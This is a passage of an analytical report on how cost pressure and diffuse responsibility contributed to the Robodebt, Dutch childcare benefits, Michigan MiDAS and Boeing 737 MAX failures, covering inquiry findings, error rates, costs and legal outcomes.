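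Replying did not always prevent averaging. Some people logged on and confirmed a correct total for the year, but nobody had warned them that the system would then spread it evenly across the year. Many others never saw the letter, because the department had sent it to an old address or to an online account they no longer checked. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch, so the department had reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had decided the cases of 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

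Officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, but in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made averaging the default and greatly sped up the process. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, matching the number of files its officers used to review in a year.

### What the scheme cost

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the emeritus law professor Terry Carney (2026) counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The government had to refund or cancel A$1.751 billion, of which it had already collected A$746 million from about 381,000 people.

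The Commission also estimated the scheme's effect on the budget. The prime minister read out the estimates on the day of publication, as recorded in Shorten's *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* gives the figure for promised savings, which is higher than the original A$1.7 billion because later budgets extended the scheme to more years.

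| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Savings promised | 4,700 |
| Savings achieved | 406.2 |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | 971.4 |
| Net cost | 565.2 |

The scheme therefore delivered about 9% of the promised savings and cost more than twice what it saved. These figures leave out the wider costs to society, which the Commission did not try to measure. They also predate a further settlement in 2025, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. That settlement cost the government A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in extra compensation. Adding it roughly doubles the net cost, to A$1.1 billion.

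Officials made two mistaken assumptions in the business case. The first was that hundreds of thousands of mismatches meant as many debts. But a mismatch did not prove an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the 20,000 most promising files for each year, so the rest were likely to be worth much less. The second was that the website would replace staff. It failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of people on short-term contracts and from labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries. This partly reversed the replacement of staff, but the new workers answered complaints about debts instead of checking whether the debts existed.

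### Who answered for Robodebt

Several bodies could have held the department to account while the scheme was running. People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, and Carney counts about 210 rulings against Robodebt at the tribunal's first level. The department corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept averaging everyone else's income. It appealed none of these rulings. The tribunal held first-level hearings in private and did not publish its reasons, but an appeal would have led to a public hearing and perhaps a ruling that undermined the whole scheme. Carney and the Royal Commission both consider the failure to appeal deliberate.

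In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that could make the department answer for individual debts, but not for the rule that produced all the debts. Carney calculates that only about one debt in 2,000 reached outside review. People first had to go through internal reviews, and the debt notices did not explain how the department had worked out the amount.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the Ombudsman recent legal advice that supported averaging. However, its own lawyers had advised it in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. When the Ombudsman pressed for the 2014 advice, officials handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The Ombudsman accepted the explanation and reported that the scheme's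 rules accurately reflected the law. For the next two years, ministers cited that report to defend the scheme against critics.

In August 2018 an outside law firm gave draft advice that income averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, after two people had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence.

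The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The latter's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both had since retired.

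The anti-corruption commission referred neither of them for prosecution. It did not have enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because a criminal court could not hear key admissions witnesses had made during the investigation. Obtaining an explanation this way therefore made criminal punishment harder to impose.

The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had taken the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison failed in his responsibility to make sure that cabinet was properly informed. The anti-corruption commission was instead considering whether he had been dishonest, but it also took a more forgiving view of what a minister can be expected to notice. Robodebt was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that year's budget.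 The cabinet committee met for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members relied on finance department summaries and seldom looked at the proposals. Morrison's department had certified that the scheme needed no new law.

This is the problem of many hands, because everyone in the chain could point to somebody else who had checked. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the Royal Commission and a long-standing opponent of the scheme, summarised the evidence as a nursery rhyme in which Morrison blamed Social Services, Social Services blamed Human Services, and Human Services blamed other people in Human Services. The result fits Thompson's theory, since nobody has personally answered for the 794,000 debts, although two officials answered for two deceptions. One reason for the difference, according to the anti-corruption commission, is that serious maladministration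 is often not corruption.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, based on information they supply, and have to repay it if that information is wrong. From the early 2010s, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or demanded money back from them for small errors, and many fell deeply into debt. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry established what had happened. A second inquiry, which could question witnesses under oath, examined why it had happened and published its findings in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

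The second inquiry found that the government had made benefits agencies cut spending for years, believing this would do no harm, and had left them to decide where to cut. The quality of service fell. The cuts also led the agencies to rely on business cases to fund their work. In a business case for fraud control, the revenue comes from the people under investigation.

For example, an agency might ask for €10 million to hire fraud inspectors and promise that they will recover €30 million. If the finance ministry agreed, it would count on the €30 million. If the inspectors then found that most of the suspicious claims were honest and recovered only €5 million, they would have done their job properly, but the agency would be €25 million short. The easiest way to make up the shortfall would be to become less willing to accept that a claim is honest. The inquiry concluded that the proceeds gave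 officials a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed", and that these perverse incentives, together with badly considered cuts, had made fraud policy harsher.

Australia's Robodebt saved money by removing investigators, while the Dutch business case paid for investigations and gave the organisation a financial interest in their results. An office that keeps its human reviewers can therefore still lose the check they provide if its budget depends on their finding something wrong.

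In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a risk model to score applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and that officials weren't told why the model had selected a case. The parliamentary inquiry also found that officials' use of risk profiles made certain groups more likely to be suspected, which violated their rights to privacy and equal treatment.

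But the model only influenced whom officials investigated. The law, and how officials and judges interpreted it, determined the size of the debts. The tax authority held that a parent who could not account for part of the childcare costs had to repay the whole benefit, often for a full year, and the highest administrative court accepted this until 2019. Legislators had also blurred the distinction between fraud and mistakes, so a missing signature could get someone labelled a fraudster. Officials also sometimes stopped payments to every parent who used a particular childminding agency because they suspected the agency, which they could have done without a model.

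The tax authority's model selected parents for checks in a discriminatory way, and the authority then demanded more than parents had been overpaid. These two failures need separate remedies, and only the first has much to do with automation. Replacing the model with a fair lottery, with no other change, would still have ruined families, though different ones. If the authority had kept the model but asked parents to repay only what they had been overpaid, the checks would still have been discriminatory, but far fewer people would have lost their homes.

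The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election. Its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. The 2024 inquiry held the cabinet, parliament, the administering bodies and the courts responsible, and added that MPs and journalists had helped drive the demand for toughness. All of them probably did contribute, but blaming every branch of the state comes close to what Thompson objected to, because no one person has to justify a particular decision. The committee warned that the underlying patterns were still in place and that the scandal could happen again tomorrow.

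### MiDAS and the 93% error rate

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to Gretchen Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state had cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors had found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. MiDAS was meant to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue. Press reports at the time said the agency shed about a third of its staff around when MiDAS was introduced.

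In 2019, a federal appeals court hearing a separate lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, described how MiDAS made fraud findings. The system searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged a person's earnings over a longer period, in this case a quarter, and treated the average as what they had earned each week. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer had reason to open. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

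Fraud normally means lying on purpose, which is hard to infer from an unopened message. Carr reports that when claimants began to challenge the fraud findings, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence.

MiDAS became notorious for an error rate of 93%. The figure comes from the agency's own 2016 review of 22,427 cases in which the computer had found fraud with no human involvement. The agency reversed the finding in 20,965 of them. The rate therefore applies only to the fully automated accusations in that batch, not to all of MiDAS's accusations or to all the claims it handled, most of which never led to an accusation. A reversed fraud finding also does not always mean that the person was entitled to the money, since people can be overpaid by mistake.

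The agency later reviewed the rest of the fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. Robert Charette reported the results in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The two rows add up to about 44,000 false accusations, in line with Carr's figure of approximately 40,000. They are also the closest that any of the three cases comes to comparing decisions made with and without a human check. Accusations were about half as likely to be wrong when a person had taken part. Staff can't be credited with all of that difference, because cases weren't assigned at random and those that reached a person may have been different to begin with. Human review still performed poorly. In the second row, 44% of the fraud accusations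 were wrong, perhaps because staff were short of time or were influenced by the computer's initial flag.

For a while, the agency made money from the errors. Penalties went into a special fund, which press reports say grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. As with the Dutch business case, a false accusation brought in money until someone got it overturned, so the agency's accounts gave managers no early warning of a problem and, if anything, made the system appear to be working.

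The agency stopped the fully automated findings in 2015 and repaid the money it had taken. Some people spent the refund on the lawyers they had hired to clear their names. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people who had suffered further losses, an average of under $7,000 each. Some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. Carr reports leadership changes at the agency in 2020 and 2021, but these came at least five years after the automated findings had ended and affected later directors. Nissenbaum's point about liability applies here, because the state paid but no one had to explain in public why they had let a computer decide that people were criminals.

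### Was cost pressure the cause?

Of the three cases, Robodebt gives the best evidence that cost pressure removed a check that would have prevented the harm. The savings depended on leaving out the compliance officers, who used to ask employers for details that would have exposed the false debts. As a rough comparison, the department had matched the same kinds of data for years under the old process without a scandal on this scale.

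The evidence from Michigan is weaker. The agency was short of money, cut staff, and let a computer make findings that staff could have reviewed, but the public record contains no document showing that a manager gave up the review to save on salaries. The Dutch inquiry did find that financial incentives had made fraud control harsher, but much of the harm came from a severe law, which judges upheld even though they had no savings target.

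Some scholars instead blame the culture of the public service. Paul Henman, who studies digital government, published an article in 2025 whose subtitle says that Robodebt "was not a techno-failure". Carney groups it with research that faults an overly responsive public service, in which officials are too eager to give ministers what they want. On this view, the software was only a tool, used by officials who had stopped telling ministers what they did not want to hear.

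The record supports Henman on technology. The software did what officials had designed it to do: divide by 26. During 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office figure when a recipient did not reply. The rule was therefore unlawful before the website existed, and returning staff to the process would not have helped if they had to apply the same rule. Automation does explain the scale, because a department that needs an officer for every file can't raise 20,000 unlawful debts a week.

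Culture is harder to separate from cost. Lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, but the proposal that reached cabinet did not use the word. A culture of pleasing ministers explains why so few people objected, but these ministers wanted savings. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) quotes the Commissioner on the lengths to which officials would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The anti-corruption commission's list of factors behind Withnell's conduct is similarly mixed, including ignorance of social security law and failure to involve the lawyers, as well as a rushed timetable and a senior manager's unreasonable pressure to deliver on time and within the initial cost predictions.

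*Not My Debt* (2025), a study of Robodebt's institutional origins that Carney draws on, explains more specifically how the budget mattered. Australian departments regularly have to find savings to put to a cabinet committee. Human Services delivered benefits, but Social Services controlled the rules on who was entitled to them. Human Services could therefore save money only by delivering services more cheaply or recovering more overpayments, and Robodebt did both. A department with the same culture but other ways to meet its savings target might have proposed something less harmful.

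Politics is another rival explanation. The Australian minister had promised to be a "strong welfare cop", and Dutch politicians competed to sound tough after earlier fraud cases. Governments that distrust people on benefits may remove protections from them even when money is plentiful. This motive cannot be separated from the financial one in these three cases, because all three governments had both.

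Large-scale errors also occur without a savings drive. Carney describes how Australia's benefits computers misapplied the law on earnings that straddled two payment fortnights, causing at least 100,000 wrong payments, some too high and others too low. He calls this a long-running administrative mistake, and it seems that any complicated system could produce one like it. The case is evidence that cost pressure is not necessary for this kind of harm, but it does not show that cost pressure was unimportant in Robodebt, where officials had a warning and a reason to ignore it.

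### Why inquiries cannot say how common this is

Governments hold inquiries when an automated benefits system ends in disaster, not when one saves money and treats people properly, so a reader who knows only the inquiries will think that such systems nearly always fail. Readers can learn in detail from the inquiries how a particular check disappeared, but not what proportion of savings-driven projects end this way or whether projects with other aims do any better.

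*Automating Public Services: Learning from Cancelled Systems* (2022), by Joanna Redden and colleagues, covers 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled, in areas such as benefits, child protection and policing. There were usually several reasons, including doubts within government about whether the system worked, legal challenges, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. Most of these systems never became national scandals, so the sample is less extreme than a set of public inquiries. It also shows that agencies sometimes notice a bad system and stop it themselves.

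Every system in the study had been paused or cancelled, so the study would miss systems that worked well and systems whose harm nobody discovered. To measure the effect of cost pressure, researchers would need a list of automated systems compiled before their outcomes were known, recording which ones had to deliver savings and which checks each one removed. Few governments publish enough information for researchers to compile one. The Australian government requires its departments to disclose their use of AI, but a review that Carney cites found compliance patchy.

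### What Australia changed afterwards

According to Services Australia, the agency that took over from Human Services, the government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. It rejected a further proposal to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents. Carney tested the resulting reforms by imagining a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality, so that no court could strike it down, and asking who would stop it. He had criticised Robodebt's legality while it was still running, so he is not a neutral judge, but he gives the reforms credit where he thinks they deserve it.

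He finds that a person with a wrong debt is now better off. A new Administrative Review Tribunal has replaced the old one and can publish its important rulings on benefits, so a department can no longer keep its defeats from the public by declining to appeal. Officials also have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman with investigations. These changes block the particular ways Human Services and Social Services avoided accountability. But they still depend on people complaining, and if only one wrong decision in 2,000 reaches the tribunal, the other 1,999 will be corrected only if somebody applies the ruling more widely.

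Under the new law, the tribunal's president may refer a problem that affects many people to ministers, departments and the Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that the reforms revived. A department then has three months to report what it has done. The first referral concerned the earnings that straddled two fortnights. The department suspended recovery of those debts reasonably quickly, which it had not done in the Robodebt years. The council, however, declined to hold an inquiry. By contrast, Carney says, the British government refused to fix a similar fault in Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, on the grounds that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

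A second Australian case is less reassuring. Officials used to have to cancel an unemployed person's payments for breaking certain rules. In April 2022 parliament gave them a choice, but nobody changed the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. After the responsible department recognised the problem, it took ten months to pause the cancellations. The Ombudsman found poor coordination, too little investment in the system and no continuing oversight. The tribunal had not detected the fault. In December 2025 the department promised that public servants would again take part in every decision to penalise someone.

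The Royal Commission had also recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which departments would explain their systems in plain language and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. It suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit these systems without waiting for complaints. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024 and promised in July 2026 to develop one. Carney could find no body with clear powers of enforcement. From 10 December 2026, privacy law will require organisations to disclose when a computer program makes significant decisions about people, but not how it makes them. Federal policy now requires departments to designate who is accountable for each use of AI.

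Two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dealt with the business case. The commission wanted officials to document the assumptions behind any savings they expected from recovering overpayments, and to give the finance department enough material to test those assumptions. In 2015, that might have led someone to ask why the files officers had passed over should be worth as much as the ones they had picked. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has implemented the first recommendation, along with rules that require budget proposals to include any legal advice on whether they need a change in the law.

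Carney doubts that this is enough, because departments are still under the same pressure to find savings. He points out that governments keep large savings measures secret until budget day, when the savings are already in the forecasts. This makes it hard to follow the usual advice for preventing another Robodebt, which is to consult the people affected before building anything. He suggests launching any such scheme as a trial that officials must be free to change after hearing from the people it affects. The finance department would have to accept from the start that the savings might shrink, which he expects to be as hard to arrange as it was for Robodebt.

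## Investigations of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, and investigators in several countries examined why. As in the government cases, there is a written record about money and missing safeguards. Lion Air Flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, software that few pilots had heard of pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

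*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the fullest account of how this software came about. The committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe. Only the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its language is often accusatory, but it quotes many internal documents.

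### What MCAS did

In 2011 Airbus was winning orders with the A320neo, which burned less fuel than Boeing's 737. Boeing chose to fit new engines to the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. One industry analyst estimated the cost at about $3 billion for the new engines and around $10 billion for a new aircraft.

The MAX's engines were larger than the old ones, and the 737, a 1960s design, sits close to the ground. Boeing therefore mounted the new engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft behaved when its nose was high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, air no longer flows smoothly over the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing lift. At high angles of attack, the MAX's engine casings produced some lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which tended to tip the nose up further. A pilot pulling back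 on the controls would have felt them become lighter as a stall approached, which certification rules do not allow.

Boeing dealt with this by writing software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), its purpose was to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

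The MAX has two sensors for the angle of attack, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. If an aircraft is climbing normally at an angle of 5 degrees and the sensor in use reads 21 degrees too high, the computer receives 26 degrees, which would mean a stall, and MCAS pushes the nose down. The pilot brings it back up with a switch on the control column. That resets MCAS, and five seconds later it acts on the same false reading and pushes the nose down again.

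The original version was much weaker. It worked only at high speed, needed two signals (a large angle of attack and a strong g-force), and moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 the programme's two most senior managers approved a version that needed no g-force signal at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The stabiliser could tilt just under five degrees in that direction, so two activations could take it to its limit if the pilots did not respond.

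The House committee found that Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct any malfunction. Federal guidance assumed that they would react within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a 2012 simulator test and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing engineers recorded this in at least six versions of an internal document on MCAS between 2015 and 2018. Boeing therefore had evidence that pilots, who were in effect the human review of MCAS, might not have enough time to correct a malfunction.

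### The two flights

The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the aircraft with a second-hand sensor that a Florida firm had rebuilt. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on that evening's flight to Jakarta, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit's spare seat told the crew to flip two switches that cut the power to the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely. The captain listed several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next morning's crew did not know how the earlier crew had stopped MCAS. It pushed their nose down more than 20 times.

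The Ethiopian aircraft had no known technical problem before takeoff. Soon after takeoff, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and MCAS activated four times. This crew did flip the switches that cut power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

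Factors other than the software contributed to both accidents. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the reliance on one sensor, but also the badly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete log entry, and the crew's poor manual flying and use of checklists. The mechanic had supplied photographs as evidence that the sensor was installed properly, but investigators determined that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the Florida firm's repair licence.

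Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, emphasized MCAS. American and French investigators who had taken part objected that it said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power, which let the aircraft gain speed. The House committee cites press reports that the captain had not trained on the airline's MAX simulator. It adds that three of the four pilots on the two flights had each flown 737s for more than 4,200 hours, while the fourth, the Ethiopian first officer, had only 207.

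The Lion Air passengers might well have survived if the sensor had worked or the log had been complete. The design of MCAS was still at fault, because a well-designed safety system should tolerate a broken sensor and an imperfect crew. On the Ethiopian flight, simply comparing the two sensors would have shown that one was wrong. FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands among the safety issues to be resolved before the MAX flew again.

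Accident investigators can establish this sequence with great confidence because flight recorders log the sensor readings, the stabiliser's position and the pilots' responses second by second. The recorders do not show why engineers decided years earlier to rely on one sensor. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is also to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Evidence about motive has to come from Boeing's contracts, minutes and emails.

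### The price of simulator training

When an airline buys a new version of an aircraft its pilots already fly, the FAA decides how much extra training they need. The training has five levels, from A, which can consist of reading a printed sheet, to E. Boeing wanted the MAX to need no more than Level B, which pilots can do on a computer. Simulator sessions would have cost its customers money and kept their pilots from flying, and simulators were scarce.

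In December 2011, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American buyer of the MAX, and agreed to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. By early 2017, Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and options on another 191. The requirement would therefore have cost Boeing at least $200 million on Southwest's firm orders, and at least $391 million if the airline exercised all its options.

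Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective". Boeing staff recognised early on that MCAS put this objective at risk. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Those present agreed to describe it as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s had.

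An engineer had proposed another safeguard that February, called synthetic airspeed, in which the computer calculates airspeed independently to check the measured value. Boeing's 787 had it, but managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. Boeing had also cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to lower the programme's costs.

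The strategy worked in August 2016, when the FAA provisionally accepted Level B training, which it estimated pilots could finish in about two hours. When foreign airlines asked about simulator training the following year, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, discouraged them and persuaded at least one to do without it. He told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

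This resembles budget substitution. Software made the new aircraft feel like the old one, and that similarity was used to justify leaving out training. Leaving it out also deprived pilots of knowledge that the design depended on, since they were supposed to be the backup when MCAS went wrong.

The MAX case differs considerably from the welfare cases. Boeing did not dismiss anyone whose job was to check the stabiliser, and the MAX carried as many pilots as its predecessor. The airlines saved on training, while Boeing gained sales. Boeing created MCAS because the aircraft needed something of the kind to meet the rules on stalls, not to avoid simulator training. The wish to save on training therefore explains how Boeing described MCAS better than it explains why MCAS existed.

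The rejection of synthetic airspeed comes closest to showing that cost was a cause, since emails record that managers refused this check partly because of its price. It is less certain that the check would have stopped MCAS from acting on a false angle-of-attack reading. Simulator training would have helped only if the sessions had included an MCAS failure. The documents on training do not explain why MCAS used only one sensor. Boeing may have chosen one sensor to save money, or engineers may have thought one was enough for a weak system and failed to reconsider when they made the system stronger.

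Boeing evidently put its engineers under cost pressure even though it was not short of money. The economist William Lazonick calculated that it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, and suggested that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

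Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the plant that built the MAX, asked the 737's general manager in 2018 to consider halting production over safety concerns, as the military would have done. Pierson testified that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." The reply is some evidence of Boeing's priorities, but Pierson was complaining about how the company built the aircraft, and MCAS was a fault in the design.

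### Who knew about MCAS

The FAA does not have enough staff to examine every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees, called authorised representatives, check designs on its behalf. In Bovens's terms, the actor employed some of the people in the forum. Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, while it was seeking approval for the MAX. Of those who answered, 39% said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

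Knowledge of MCAS became thinner the further people were from its designers, as the House committee's findings show:

| Group | What they knew | What they did not know or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing engineers and test pilots | The ten-second test result, and colleagues' questions about the single sensor and repeated activation | They discounted the questions |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | At least four knew the test result, and one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 | The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA |
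| Michael Teal, who approved the redesign | MCAS would have more power at low speed | It used one sensor, it could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had reacted too slowly |
| FAA officials who approved the manual | The original, weaker MCAS | The redesign, until after the Lion Air crash |
| Airlines and their pilots | The MAX was supposed to fly like the older 737 | In most cases that MCAS existed, until November 2018 |

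Teal's position is a clear case of the problem of many hands. He approved the design on the advice of engineers he did not supervise. He told the committee, "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me." He had the authority to refuse the redesign but not the information he needed to judge it, so he was a nominal owner of MCAS.

After a test flight in June 2016, one engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, but noted that a pilot who fought MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, which is roughly what happened on the Lion Air flight. The reply reads like an honest misjudgement, and nothing in it suggests that the writer was weighing lives against money.

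On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the stronger MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The timing of this decision looks more suspicious, but it does not prove intent, and the committee says it is unclear whether anyone had coordinated the request with the approval.

The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle sensors disagreed, but a software error stopped the alert from working on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing realised this in August 2017 and planned to fix the fault in 2020, with the consent of a Boeing employee acting for the FAA. It told neither the agency nor the airlines. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA did not consider the alert essential for safety, but said that Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved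 design.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, reviewed the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The panel judged that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's proposals properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the new design. Like the committee, the panel found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives. These findings support the committee on the main point and come from a panel that was not made up of American politicians.

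But more staff might not have been enough. On another MAX safety question, how to protect the rudder cable from flying engine parts, FAA managers sided with Boeing against 18 of the agency's officials, including 13 technical experts. Those experts had the time and knowledge to check the design but lacked the authority to overrule their managers.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted an emergency notice to airlines that mentioned MCAS, then deleted the reference. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, with more than 2,900 deaths. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A draft internal review, dated a month before the Ethiopian crash, found that Boeing had complied with the rules. If that is right, the rules were part of the problem, because Boeing's staff had no legal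 duty to share much of the information they kept from the FAA.

### From the pilots to the company

Early on, several commentators and politicians blamed the pilots. The writer William Langewiesche, a former pilot, argued in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that poor airmanship had brought down both aircraft. Others suggested that American crews would have coped. Dan Carey, then head of the American Airlines pilots' union, told Congress that this claim was presumptuous and unsupported by facts.

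The pilots were blamed at first and nearly became a moral crumple zone, but the second crash made it much harder to treat the first as one crew's mistake. By the end of 2019, official reports had set out Boeing's part in detail. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job that December. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the securities regulator's claim that he had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

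In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing only with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company kept to the terms. According to the agreement, senior management had not facilitated the misconduct.

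Forkner was the only person to face criminal charges. Prosecutors said he discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, and told a colleague he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but never corrected his statements to them. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him of the change and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining fraud counts.

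The verdict shows only that the jury was not convinced of a crime, and Forkner may still not have told the FAA everything he should have. Although Boeing had admitted that its employees committed fraud, no court had convicted any of them of it. Even convicting Forkner would not have explained the aircraft's most dangerous features, because he had not designed MCAS or approved the redesign.

In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper programme for preventing fraud. Boeing agreed that July to plead guilty, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal in December, partly because of how it provided for choosing an independent monitor. Under an agreement of May 2025, the department would not prosecute, and Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion. This included a fine of $243.6 million and $444.5 million for the victims'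 families, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Boeing, DOJ seek judge’s approval for deal opposed by crash victims’ families* (2025).

Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. That fear was reasonable, since Forkner had been acquitted. Some families wanted a trial, but a lawyer for Boeing said that more than 60 families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

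Judge O'Connor had once said that Boeing's offence might be the deadliest corporate crime in American history. According to Fortune (2025), the new agreement let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, and O'Connor wrote that it failed to secure the necessary accountability. He nevertheless dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025, because he had little power to refuse when prosecutors had given reasons and had not acted in bad faith.

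The families appealed and lost. On 31 March 2026, the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors had respected the families' right to be consulted and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). It refused in May to rehear the case. The prosecution is over unless Boeing breaks the 2025 agreement, in which case the department can revive the charge. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) reported that payments from the new fund were about to begin in September. Divided equally, the fund would provide about $1.28 million for each of the 346 victims.

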